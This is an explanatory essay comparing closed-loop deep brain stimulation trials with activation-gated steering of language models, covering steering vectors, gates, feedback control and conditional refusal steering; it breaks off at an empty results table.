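# What closed-loop brain stimulation can teach about activation-gated steering of AI models

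## Closed-loop brain stimulation and gated steering as feedback loops

Closed-loop brain stimulation is a medical treatment in which a device switches or adjusts electrical stimulation of the nervous system according to a signal measured from the patient's body. Activation-gated steering changes how an artificial neural network behaves while it runs. Software reads the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and alters them only when they meet some condition. Both methods have a sensor, an intervention, and a rule that links the intervention to what the sensor measures.

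According to *Advances in closed-loop deep brain stimulation devices* (Parastarfeizabadi and Kouzani, 2017), doctors first tried seizure-triggered stimulators on patients in the early 2000s, so medicine has a long head start on gated steering. Whether its lessons help people who steer language models depends on how closely the two feedback loops resemble each other.

### The loop in the clinic

Most of the clinical evidence comes from deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which a surgeon implants thin electrode leads in a deep brain region such as the subthalamic nucleus and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin. In the standard treatment, the generator sends pulses all day at settings that a neurologist chooses by trial and error and revises every three to twelve months. This is open-loop stimulation, which is constant or follows a fixed schedule regardless of what the nervous system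 is doing. Open-loop DBS is usually called "continuous" DBS.

A closed-loop device needs a biomarker, a measured signal that indicates a disease state or a symptom. Most closed-loop DBS takes its biomarker from the local field potential, the small fluctuating voltage that nearby nerve cells jointly produce in the surrounding tissue. Parastarfeizabadi and Kouzani compare it with two alternatives. Scalp electrodes need no surgery, but they blur together everything within 3 to 9 centimetres. Recordings of single nerve cells resolve about 0.2 millimetres but need recalibration to stay stable. The local field potential resolves about a millimetre and is quite stable over long periods. The lead that delivers the stimulation can also record it, which is probably the deciding advantage.

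The device amplifies and filters the voltage, computes a feature of it, such as the power in one frequency band, and passes the result to a controller that sets the next stretch of stimulation. The cycle then repeats with the next window of signal. DBS that works this way is called "adaptive". Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026), in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, find much the same chain in implants that restore movement or speech.

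In Parkinson's disease, the usual biomarker is beta power, the strength of brain oscillations at about 13 to 30 cycles per second. It tends to be high when movement is slow and stiff. In epilepsy, a responsive neurostimulation (RNS) implant stimulates when it detects chosen patterns of brain activity, typically those that mark a seizure's start. For essential tremor, the electrodes usually sit in the thalamus, and closed-loop systems take their signal from the thalamus or from an accelerometer, as Kachhadia, Sibhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation*. For chronic pain, the target is often the spinal cord, where some stimulators measure the evoked compound action potential (ECAP), the summed electrical response of nerve fibres to a pulse, to find out how much of the stimulation reached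 the fibres.

### Steering a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector by adding numbers computed from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token is called the activation, written h below. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, it has 1,600 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

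Steering relies on an empirical regularity: many properties of text, such as politeness or a particular topic, correspond roughly to directions in this space of vectors. To find such a direction, researchers compare examples. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the recipe needs only two contrasting prompts. The researchers run the model on both, record the activation at the same layer each time, and subtract one from the other. A single pair gives a noisy answer, and later work, which *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) reviews, averaged over many examples:

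v = (mean activation on examples with the behaviour) − (mean activation on examples without it)

Researchers usually rescale v to length 1. The result is a steering vector, a direction that makes a behaviour more or less likely when someone adds it to the activations. There are other ways to get one. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, build theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Either way, the intervention is one line of arithmetic:

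h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers the model away from the behaviour. The video tutorial *Neurostimulation‑Style Steering of LLMs* shows the effect of increasing α in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers. Its presenter added a vector for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 and asked the model for business ideas. At α = 4, the suggestions drifted towards food and bakeries. At α = 8, they turned to wine and travel, and when asked who it was, the model called itself a large metal structure. Much larger values produce gibberish.

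Constant steering applies the same vector at the same strength to every input. It is the counterpart of continuous DBS and has a similar weakness. Many tokens already agree with the desired behaviour. Eshraghi and colleagues argue that steering those tokens gains little and still moves the activations away from those that occurred in training, which makes the output less fluent.

### Adding the gate

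Gated steering applies the vector only when the activations pass a test:

h' = h + g(h)αv

Here g(h) is 1 if a score s(h) passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The score often comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the model's state from its activations. A simpler score is the projection of h onto v, which measures how far the activation already extends along v.

In a toy example, activations have only two entries and v = (1, 0) points towards insulting language. Steering uses α = −3, to push away from insults, and the gate has a threshold of 2. A token with activation (0.5, 2) scores 0.5, so the gate stays shut and the activation doesn't change. A token with activation (4, 2) scores 4, so the gate opens and the activation becomes (1, 2). Constant steering would also have moved the first, harmless token, to (−2.5, 2).

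The parts of the two loops line up fairly well:

| Part of the loop | Adaptive DBS | Gated steering |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | local field potential near the electrode | activation at a chosen layer and token |
| Trigger | for example, beta power above a threshold | score s(h) past a threshold |
| Intervention | current pulses | added vector αv |
| Step of the clock | a fraction of a second | one token |
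| Dose | electrical energy delivered | total steering strength |

The last row matters for interpreting any experiment in either field. A gate usually reduces the dose, so a gated system may cause less trouble than a constant one only because its dose is smaller. To test whether the gating itself helps, an experimenter needs a matched-dose control, a comparison arm that receives the same total dose without the trigger or feedback under test. Eshraghi and colleagues match the dose by fixing α and giving every method the same budget, meaning the fraction of tokens it may steer. With a budget of a quarter and an answer of 200 tokens, an informed gate and a gate that selects tokens at random both steer about 50, and only the choice of tokens differs.

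### Three designs under one name

The term "closed-loop" covers several designs. Medical terminology is loose, and the review *Closed-loop neuromodulation* lists "adaptive", "responsive" and "smart" as other names for the same thing. Machine-learning papers have adopted this loose usage. It helps to sort the designs by how the signal affects the dose.

The simplest design switches its output when it detects a particular state. ADAPT-PD, a clinical trial of adaptive DBS in Parkinson's disease, included such a controller. According to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, the stimulator raises its amplitude to an upper limit when power in the chosen band exceeds a threshold, and reduces it towards a lower limit when power falls below the threshold. RNS implants and the gate g(h) also switch in response to a detected state.

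Other systems scale the dose to the state. *Developments in Deep Brain Stimulators for Successful Aging Towards Smart Devices* treats this as the alternative to on/off control, with longer or stronger stimulation when the biomarker is more pronounced. In a model, this means replacing the fixed α with one that depends on h. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, choose a target for how strongly a feature should be present and measure the shortfall. If the target along v is 5 and the activation projects to 2, the shortfall is 3, and they prove that adding 3v is the smallest change that reaches the target. Their full method also multiplies the correction by a matrix calculated from the network's weights, because a change made at one layer reaches later layers in altered form.

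The most demanding design corrects the dose by its measured effect. For models, this is what feedback steering means here. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steer a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a robot arm. To make the arm move higher, they set a target of twice its initial height and compute the error e, the target minus the actual height, at every time step. The steering strength then follows a rule that control engineers have used for a century, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

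α(t) = K_P · e(t) + K_I · (sum of all errors so far) + K_D · (e(t) − e(t−1))

The three constants K are gains set by the designer. The term with K_P responds to the present error. The sum builds up when a small error persists, so the push grows until the arm reaches its target. The last term reduces the push when the error is shrinking fast, which limits overshoot. Babu and colleagues keep α between 0 and 20, because stronger interventions made the robot fail at its task. The controller responds to the measured height of the arm, an outcome in the simulated world. The network's activations can often represent a height as well, but a single pass cannot compute a speed, because the network works out each movement from the current observation alone. A pain stimulator that adjusts its current according to the ECAP also corrects the dose based on its measured effect.

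In practice the designs overlap, and whether one forms a feedback loop depends on whether the sensor is placed where it picks up the effects of stimulation. According to *Unraveling the complexities of programming neural adaptive deep brain stimulation*, a good input for adaptive DBS should relate to the patient's impairment and change consistently under stimulation. A signal that tracks the impairment but does not respond to stimulation can indicate when to act, but not whether the action worked. Beta power meets both criteria, so even a crude beta-triggered switch forms a feedback loop, because stimulation suppresses beta and falling beta turns the stimulation down.

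Similarly, when a gate operates at every token, steering one token changes the text and the stored activations from which the model computes the next, so the next score already includes some of the effect. Eshraghi and colleagues compare two such gates. One uses only the current activation, so it cannot distinguish a momentary dip from a steady drift away from the target. The other also keeps an average of recent shortfalls, giving older ones less weight, and raises the probability of steering while the text remains below the target. It only switches steering on or off and leaves α unchanged, but its pattern of switching corrects for the results of earlier steering.

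A gate that tests the prompt only once has no feedback. Conditional activation steering can work this way, using a test on the prompt's activations to decide whether to steer the whole answer. Different prompts get different treatment, but the model processes the prompt before any steering happens, so steering can't change the test score. The gate therefore can't strengthen steering that proves too weak, or stop it if the answer goes wrong. A heating system controlled by an outdoor thermometer has the same limitation, because warming the room doesn't turn the heating down. Control engineers call this feedforward control. The veterinary *Case Report* on a dog with prolonged seizures makes the same distinction for a stimulator, with separate pathways for fixed settings, for feedback from a sensor, and for adjustments that anticipate daily rhythms.

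Methods labelled closed-loop in the literature do not always meet this test. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) presents a PID method as a closed-loop design. Its error signal is the difference between the mean activations of two datasets, and the integral term adds up this difference from layer to layer. But all of this is computed beforehand, on training examples. Skifstad and colleagues object that the result is effectively open-loop, and they seem right, because the vectors are fixed before a user's prompt arrives. The design process does involve feedback, since the sequential version accounts for steering at earlier layers before it calculates the vectors for later ones. In use, however, the method adds those vectors to the activations at a set strength, which amounts to constant steering.

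### Who has compared the two

Few explicit comparisons between steering and neurostimulation exist, and they concern open-loop stimulation. The fullest is in the Eiffel Tower tutorial, *Neurostimulation‑Style Steering of LLMs*. Its presenter calls the two "loosely analogous" and likens the electrode to a hook, a function that runs whenever the model finishes a given layer. The tutorial uses constant steering. The lay summary of *Steer Like the LLM* briefly compares steering to a neuroscientist stimulating a brain region to trigger a behaviour.

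Older and more technical work draws on brain stimulation experiments rather than therapy. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) "micro-stimulated" units in an image classifier, following experiments in monkeys, and could bias it towards a chosen digit. Stimulating the first layer, however, almost always made recognition worse for every digit. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) simulated electrical stimulation in a network, with the effect fading with distance from the electrode, and used the simulation to predict how real stimulation would shift monkeys' visual choices. *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) is close to activation steering, but its "stimulation" altered brain-scan data before it was fed to a language model, rather than the model's own activations.

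No published work appears to compare gated or feedback steering with adaptive or responsive stimulators. The groups who build feedback steering took their mathematics from control engineering, but they did not draw on clinical experience with false triggers, fading benefit and unequal doses.

### Physical differences

Whether that experience applies depends on some physical facts. One is that software can read an activation exactly. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists this among the advantages over neuroscience. According to the essay, researchers can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs without noise, and can return later to find the same neurons unchanged. A brain stimulator works from a voltage of at most about 200 microvolts, pooled over many cells. Mavrych and colleagues add that such signals drift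 as electrodes shift, tissue grows around them and the device ages. Even when software reads h exactly, a probe's interpretation of h can be wrong.

A brain also keeps changing while the controller works, so the state a device detected may have passed by the time it has measured, computed and responded. *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (2025) warns that closed-loop stimulation may do no better than open-loop if this delay exceeds the time over which neural activity is predictable. In a language model, by contrast, layer 16 does not run until the hook at layer 15 has finished. But the gate can still act too late if the model has already produced the token that mattered.

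A nervous system keeps changing during use, while a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how each layer transforms its input, usually stay frozen. Parastarfeizabadi and Kouzani note that the nervous system's reaction to constant stimulation may shift gradually with disease, behaviour and surroundings. Clinicians use the word habituation, or tolerance in older papers, for a loss of benefit over time that disease progression does not explain. A frozen network cannot habituate by rewiring itself, but it can still react to steering within a single conversation, because the steered text stays in the context and influences everything after it.

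Frozen weights also let researchers replay a run with and without the intervention. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added αv at layer 40 and had the model always select the most probable token, which removed chance from the output, so any difference between two runs came from α alone. It also ran the model with α = 0 to check whether its copy of the model behaved like the one that had produced the original answers, since replay is exact only if the software and hardware are the same too. Clinicians cannot replay a patient's treatment this way. In one tremor trial that Kachhadia and colleagues describe, three patients went through stimulation off, open-loop and closed-loop within six months. Each patient served as their own comparison, but was in a different state each time.

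Finally, gating a model's steering does not save energy as closed-loop brain stimulation does. Continuous stimulation drains the implant's battery even when symptoms are minimal, and replacing the implant means another operation, with a risk of infection. Kachhadia and colleagues count the energy saving among the strongest arguments for closing the loop. Adding a steering vector, however, takes very little computation, and a gate adds slightly more, one projection per token in the simplest case. Closed-loop stimulation is also meant to avoid the slurred speech, mood changes and muscle contractions that stimulation can cause when it does not match the patient's state. Steering has a similar problem because it makes the model's output less fluent, so the case for a gate has to rest on side effects and on how well the steering works.

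## Trials of adaptive against continuous deep brain stimulation

A closed loop makes a stimulator harder to build and to program, so it ought to do something for patients that constant stimulation does not. Neurologists have tested this mostly in Parkinson's disease, which is still the only condition for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved adaptive DBS, according to the handbook chapter *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*. (The main trial of RNS implants in epilepsy compared them with a switched-off implant, which answers a different question.)

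Continuous DBS already works well, so adaptive DBS has to improve on a strong baseline. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026), a critical review, estimates that starting DBS or a similar device-aided treatment often gives patients three to five more hours a day of well-controlled symptoms.

### Short studies in hospital

The first trial in people, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Advanced Parkinson Disease* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2013), tested eight patients between the operations to implant their electrodes and their pulse generators. The wires still came out through the scalp, so a laptop could control the stimulation. It tracked the amplitude of each patient's beta oscillations, turned stimulation on 30 to 40 milliseconds after the amplitude crossed a threshold, and turned it off when the amplitude fell back.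 The patients had taken no medication overnight. Each went through four conditions in random order, for roughly ten minutes each: no stimulation, continuous stimulation, adaptive stimulation, and random bursts unrelated to beta amplitude.

The random bursts controlled for dose, with the same voltage as adaptive stimulation and nearly the same time on (43%, compared with 44% for adaptive). Three specialists who did not know the condition scored videos of each patient's worse arm, and examiners who did know it scored the patients in person.

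| Condition | Improvement, blinded video scores | Improvement, unblinded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 49.7% | 66.2% |
| Continuous | 30.5% | 54.3% |
| Random bursts | 6.7% | 33.7% |

Adaptive stimulation scored better with both groups of raters, and the poor result for random bursts suggests that intermittent stimulation doesn't help much unless it coincides with high beta. But the examiners who knew the condition rated the improvement 16 to 27 percentage points higher than the blinded specialists did. Some of that gap may arise because stiffness is hard to judge on film. Still, the gap is about as large as the 19-point advantage of adaptive over continuous stimulation in the blinded scores, which is a reason for caution about later trials that lack blinding.

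The advantage was also small in absolute terms. Blinded scores averaged 6.3 points without stimulation, and 19% of that is little more than one point. The specialists' scores agreed only moderately. Patients rested for about five minutes between conditions, but Parkinson's symptoms go through only about half of their eventual change in the five minutes after a stimulator is turned on or off, so the effects of one condition probably carried over into the next.

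*Eight-hours conventional versus adaptive deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Bocci, Prenassi and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to eight hours per mode. The eight patients took levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, as usual and moved about freely. The adaptive mode varied the voltage in proportion to beta power, between the voltage that relieved stiffness by at least 20% and the highest voltage without side effects. The continuous mode stayed 20% below that upper limit.

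Motor scores improved by 47% under adaptive stimulation and 33% under continuous stimulation. Patients also had less dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that levodopa and stimulation can cause. Stiffness improved more under adaptive stimulation, but tremor and slowness of the arms did not differ between the two.

The order of the two modes weakens this result. Every patient had continuous stimulation on the fifth day after surgery and adaptive stimulation on the sixth, because the researchers needed the fifth day's recordings to check the calibration of the adaptive mode. The extra day of recovery could explain part of the difference. The paper describes the neurologist who scored the patients as blinded, but also calls the study open-label and non-blinded.

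*Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (An, Yin and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis, found 19 such studies published by the end of 2022, each with fewer than 15 patients, and could pool results from 12 of them. Motor function improved by 33.9% under adaptive stimulation. This figure appears to be the total improvement under adaptive stimulation rather than its advantage over continuous DBS, which also improves motor function.

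The pooled comparison of adaptive and continuous stimulation favoured adaptive stimulation. But An and colleagues found significant publication bias in that comparison, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. When they analysed symptoms separately, the two treatments were comparable for stiffness and slowness, dyskinesia, and speech. For tremor, stimulation triggered by beta activity may work less well than continuous stimulation.

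In tests of specific movements, adaptive and continuous stimulation have mostly had similar effects. *Beta-triggered adaptive deep brain stimulation during reaching movement in Parkinson's disease* compared them in 13 people who made reaching movements. Beta power normally drops just before and during a voluntary movement, so a beta-triggered device may cut stimulation when the patient most needs it. Adaptive stimulation nevertheless helped as much as continuous stimulation. *Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment* compared the two double-blind in seven people, some of whom had freezing of gait, a sudden inability to step forward, and also found similar effects.

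### Small trials in daily life

The best evidence that adaptive stimulation can beat carefully tuned continuous stimulation comes from a study of four men. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2024) first searched each patient's recordings for the signal that best separated periods when medication was working from periods when it had worn off. In all four, they chose gamma oscillations, which are faster than beta and synchronize with the stimulation pulses. The device then gave less stimulation while the medication was active and more as it wore off.

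Each patient received both treatments in random order, without being told which was on. Motor symptoms and quality of life were better with adaptive stimulation, even though clinicians had optimised the continuous settings. News reports put the improvement at 50% but differed on what had improved. PsyPost's *Self-tuning brain implants reduce Parkinson's symptoms by 50% in new study* refers to symptoms, while Physics World's *Adaptive deep brain stimulation reduces Parkinson's disease symptoms* refers to "bothersome side effects". Koeglsperger and colleagues describe the result as less time with bothersome motor symptoms, which fits the trial better.

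PsyPost reports that three of the four patients correctly guessed when they were on adaptive stimulation, so the blinding was imperfect. They may have guessed correctly because the treatment was working and they felt better, but once a patient has guessed, expectation can add to the effect. NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* calls for trials in larger and more diverse groups, which are needed because this trial had only four patients, all men.

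*Adaptive vs Conventional Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation* (Isaias, Marceglia and colleagues, 2024) reports a somewhat larger blinded trial, which found less benefit from adaptive stimulation. Fifteen patients used each mode at home for two weeks and recorded their "good hours", when medication and stimulation controlled their symptoms without troublesome dyskinesia. They averaged 12.0 good hours a day on adaptive stimulation and 11.2 on continuous, with standard deviations of 5.6 and 4.1 hours. Motor scores in the clinic were also similar, but 90% of the patients chose to continue with adaptive stimulation.

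*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports a similar pattern in eight patients who knew which type of stimulation they were receiving. Their general well-being improved significantly over two weeks, but their movement showed only a trend toward improvement. Analyzed individually, three of the eight improved significantly, but six chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

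Tourette syndrome, which causes involuntary tics, looks like a better fit for closed-loop stimulation, because tics come in episodes and a device could stay off between them. Robertson (2023), in *Advances in Tourette's syndrome*, summarises a trial in which surgeons implanted stimulators in the thalamus of six patients. Two could not take part in the comparison because closed-loop technology was not available when they had surgery. The researchers found no significant difference in tic severity between closed-loop and open-loop stimulation, but with so few patients they could have missed even a large one, so the trial does not support either method over the other. Robertson also notes short battery life and a high number of adverse events.

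### ADAPT-PD

ADAPT-PD was much larger than any of these trials and tested adaptive DBS in patients' homes for months. Medtronic, which makes the stimulator, used the trial to seek approval for the adaptive mode. The FDA approved it on February 20, 2025, according to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025).

The trial enrolled 68 people who were stable on continuous DBS, 57 of whom had a strong enough signal. Clinicians tried adaptive settings in 52, and 45 could use at least one of the two adaptive modes. The single-threshold mode reacts within a fraction of a second, while the dual-threshold mode adjusts over minutes to keep the signal between two thresholds. Thirty patients tolerated both modes, ten tolerated only the dual-threshold mode, and five tolerated only the single-threshold mode.

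The outcome was the number of good hours per day. Patients filled in a diary every half hour for at least three days on continuous stimulation, and again at the end of about 30 days in each adaptive mode. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results. Other figures come from a conference abstract, *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, and from *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, a trial overview by the manufacturer, Medtronic.

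| Compared with continuous DBS | Single threshold | Dual threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients evaluated | 35 | 40 | Bronte-Stewart and colleagues |
| Patients who met the revised criterion | 79% | 91% | Bronte-Stewart and colleagues |
| Change in good hours per day, mean ± standard deviation | +0.6 ± 3.6 | +1.4 ± 3.0 | Conference abstract |
| Patients better / worse | 13 / 16 | 22 / 13 | Koeglsperger and colleagues |
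| Energy delivered, mean change | −15% | −13% | Medtronic |
| Energy delivered, median change | −13% | −11% | Conference abstract |

The 79% and 91% represent a modest achievement, because patients only had to keep roughly the good hours they had on continuous stimulation. The trial's goal was for at least half of the patients in each mode to do so. The original criterion allowed a loss of up to one standard deviation, but after the trial was designed, the researchers changed the limit to two hours a day. This change does not seem to have raised the success rates, since the conference abstract had reported higher ones, 92% and 95%, presumably under the original criterion.

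Two hours is still a generous allowance. Suppose adaptive stimulation had no average effect, and the changes in patients' good hours between the two diaries had a standard deviation of three hours, as they did in the dual mode. If those changes followed a bell curve, 75% of patients would lose less than two hours and count as successes.

The average gain in good hours, which is more informative, was 1.4 hours a day in the dual mode, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.5. The gain is therefore unlikely to be zero but could be too small to matter, since clinicians usually regard about one hour as the smallest change worth having. The spread across patients is more than twice the average, and 13 patients had fewer good hours than before. In the single mode, more patients got worse than got better, although the average still rose slightly. Part of this spread is probably noise, because three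 days of diary entries are a rough measure of how someone is doing. The trial cannot distinguish patients harmed by adaptive stimulation from those who happened to keep their diary in a bad week.

#### What the blinding covered

The trial's only randomised, blinded comparison was between the two adaptive modes. The 30 patients who tolerated both modes used each one for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was on. The modes did not differ significantly in success rate. When Medtronic asked 28 patients which they preferred, 11 chose the dual mode and 10 the single mode, and most of the rest had no preference.

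The comparison with continuous stimulation had neither safeguard. Continuous stimulation always came first, and everyone knew when it had ended, so patients' hopes for the new technology could have influenced what they recorded in their diaries. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* calls these comparisons unblinded, and Medtronic acknowledges that it cannot conclude that adaptive DBS is superior. The Evoke trial of spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain showed that such a comparison can be blinded.

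Extra tuning could also explain the improvement. Clinicians spent up to 60 days adjusting the adaptive settings before the adaptive mode was evaluated, and no group of patients got the same attention for their continuous settings. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, clinical experience suggests that reprogramming continuous DBS typically produces gains of about the size seen in ADAPT-PD. The 1.4-hour gain could therefore come from closing the loop, the extra tuning or expectation, and the trial's design makes it impossible to tell these apart.

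#### Who stayed in the trial

Koeglsperger and colleagues also object that a third of those enrolled never reached the evaluation, many because their signal was too poor or they could not tolerate the adaptive settings. The results therefore apply to people whose brains and devices suit adaptive stimulation. Anyone who went back to continuous DBS also left the study, which makes later satisfaction ratings look better. Most stimulation-related side effects went away when clinicians changed the settings during set-up, and the device caused no serious adverse events. But the trial followed no group on continuous stimulation over the same period, so it cannot show whether adaptive stimulation is safer.

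The best answer to these criticisms is that most patients kept using adaptive stimulation, which they probably wouldn't have done if it made them feel worse. Of the 45 who completed the evaluation, 44 chose to stay on it for the long-term phase of about ten months. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Trial: Adaptive DBS Is Tolerable, Effective and Safe*, 40 later took up extended access to the technology. Many of those who stayed reported better movement, smaller fluctuations or fewer side effects.

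That reply has some merit, but the figure of 98% overstates the support for it, because the 44 patients are only 65% of everyone enrolled. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had fewer good hours on it, and their quality-of-life scores did not change. Perhaps the diary doesn't record something that patients value, such as steadier symptoms or a sense of control, or perhaps they liked having the newer treatment. The blinded trial by Isaias and colleagues makes the first explanation more plausible, because its patients also strongly preferred adaptive stimulation when their good hours were similar. But the trial was small, and its patients knew they were comparing two modes.

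Adaptive DBS seems about as good as continuous DBS for patients who can use it, and probably better for some of them, though nobody can yet predict which ones. Michal Gostkowski, who led the trial at Cleveland Clinic, calls it "just another tool for patients who need it", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### Why the benefit shrank

The early studies suggested a larger benefit than this. The decline in clinical benefit is hard to measure, because a motor score taken after ten minutes can't be compared directly with a month of diary hours. Energy use is easier to compare. Adaptive stimulation used 51% less energy than continuous stimulation in the study by Little and colleagues, 43% less in the study by Bocci and colleagues, and about 15% less on average in ADAPT-PD.

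Some of the early reduction in stimulation time was by design, because Little and colleagues adjusted each patient's threshold by hand until stimulation time fell by about half while the patient still benefited. A 30-day trial at home has to use settings that also work when the patient is walking, sleeping or waiting for the next dose of levodopa. Movement and heartbeats can contaminate the beta signal and trigger the device by mistake.

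The continuous stimulation used for comparison also improved, which made it harder for adaptive stimulation to do better. In the hospital studies, patients had received continuous stimulation for only days or minutes, and Bocci and colleagues set its voltage by a simple formula. Patients in ADAPT-PD had lived with their electrodes for an average of 3.4 years before they joined, so their neurologists had had plenty of time to refine the settings.

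Most of these causes have counterparts in language models. Testing a new gate on short answers, with prompts similar to those that produced the steering vector, is much like testing in the hospital, where the signal is strong and there are few disturbances. Long conversations that mix topics and languages are closer to home use, and the gate's score may mean something different there. A fair comparison also requires tuning constant steering as carefully as the gate. If a researcher tries fifty thresholds for the gate but only one value of α for constant steering, the gate may win because it was tuned more. The 60 days of adjustment in ADAPT-PD created the same problem.

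Other causes of the decline, such as recovery from surgery and patients' hopes for a new device, don't apply to models, although human raters who know which answers came from the gated model can still favour them. Finding out whether a benefit lasts is also much faster with models. Medicine took twelve years to get from Little's eight patients to the ADAPT-PD results, while a researcher with a frozen model can run both kinds of steering on thousands of ordinary conversations in an afternoon. The size of the decline in the clinic therefore can't predict its size in models, but a large advantage for a gate on a small, tidy test set deserves the same suspicion as the early DBS results.

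### The energy argument

Little and colleagues estimated that adaptive DBS could double the battery life of stimulators. At the time, the batteries of continuous stimulators lasted less than four years on average. They estimated that adaptive stimulation would save more than 130 microwatts, while the sensing circuits would use only about 10.

ADAPT-PD found a much smaller energy saving than Little and colleagues did. The abstract by Bronte-Stewart and colleagues gives a reduction of 15% for the single mode, while the review by Koeglsperger and colleagues gives 13% for the single mode and 11% for the dual mode. The single-mode figures probably differ because the abstract reports a mean and the review repeats the medians from the conference abstract.

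Sensing offsets part of that saving in the energy delivered to the brain. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that it can raise the device's power use by up to about 15%. According to Medtronic, battery longevity improved by a median of 5% a year in the dual mode but fell by 4% a year in the single mode. Although the single mode delivered less energy to the brain than continuous stimulation, it drained the battery sooner, probably because of the power it used to monitor the signal.

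By rough arithmetic, a gate could save a language model very little computation. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights and performs about two operations per weight for each token, or about 16 billion in total. Its activations have 4,096 entries, so adding a precomputed steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions, about one four-millionth of the total. A gate that computes a single projection needs 4,096 multiplications and nearly as many additions, about twice as many operations as the steering it might avoid. A gate that runs a sparse autoencoder at every token needs far more.

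An adaptive stimulator that only matches continuous DBS can still be worth having if it postpones an operation, but a gate that only matches constant steering of an AI model offers no comparable benefit.

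## Gated steering of language models and how it compares with constant steering

Gating has so far looked more useful in language models than in deep brain stimulation. In most published comparisons, gated steering changes the target behaviour about as much as constant steering does, with less damage to the model's other behaviour. Part of the reason is how often each intervention is needed. A patient with advanced Parkinson's disease needs treatment for most of the day, so there is little benefit in a device that turns itself down. A model meant to refuse dangerous requests needs steering only on those requests, and most requests are harmless.

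### Deciding from the prompt

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known gate, conditional activation steering (CAST), which is designed to make models refuse harmful prompts and still answer the rest. CAST uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, which here makes the model refuse. The condition vector c represents the kind of prompt that should trigger the steering.

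To find v, Lee and colleagues took 100 everyday instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca and gave each one 100 openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and 100 openings of a willing answer ("Sure! Let me"), making 10,000 contrasting pairs. They ran the model on all of them and averaged the activations over the tokens of each opening. At each layer, they then centred the data and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most. Since the paired examples differ only in whether the answer refuses or complies, this direction should separate refusals from willing answers. They found the condition vector the same way, using 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, each paired with a random Alpaca instruction, but averaged over every token of the prompt.

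The gate compares the activation h with its own projection onto c, using cosine similarity. Written out, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c:

s(h) = |h · c| / (|h| |c|)

It is 1 when the two vectors lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a function that compresses large values, which they found made the gate more predictable.)

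Suppose activations have three entries, c = (1, 0, 0), and the gate opens when the score is above 0.5. A request for help with a burglary produces the activation (3, 4, 0), which has length 5 and scores 3/5 = 0.6. A question about the euro produces (4, 8, 8), which has length 12 and scores 4/12 = 0.33. The gate opens only for the burglary request, so if v = (0, 0, 1) and α = 4, the first activation becomes (3, 4, 4) and the second does not change. A gate based on the plain projection onto c would rank the harmless prompt above the burglary request, because its projection is 4 rather than 3.

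Unlike the single-layer example, CAST tests at one layer and steers at later ones. To set up the test, Lee and colleagues searched the first half of the layers, a range of thresholds, and both directions of comparison (steer above the threshold or below it). They kept the combination with the best F1 score on the training prompts. F1 balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. The settings vary widely between models. In Hermes 2 Pro the gate opens when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048, and in Zephyr Beta it opens when the score at layer 2 is above 0.558. Lee and colleagues chose the steering layers and α by hand, and α ranged from 1.1 to 26.

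The model runs the test once, while it reads the prompt. If the prompt passes, the software adds αv at every token of the answer. Lee and colleagues tried this on 450 new harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 new harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, constant | Harmful, gated | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, constant | Harmless, gated |
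|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
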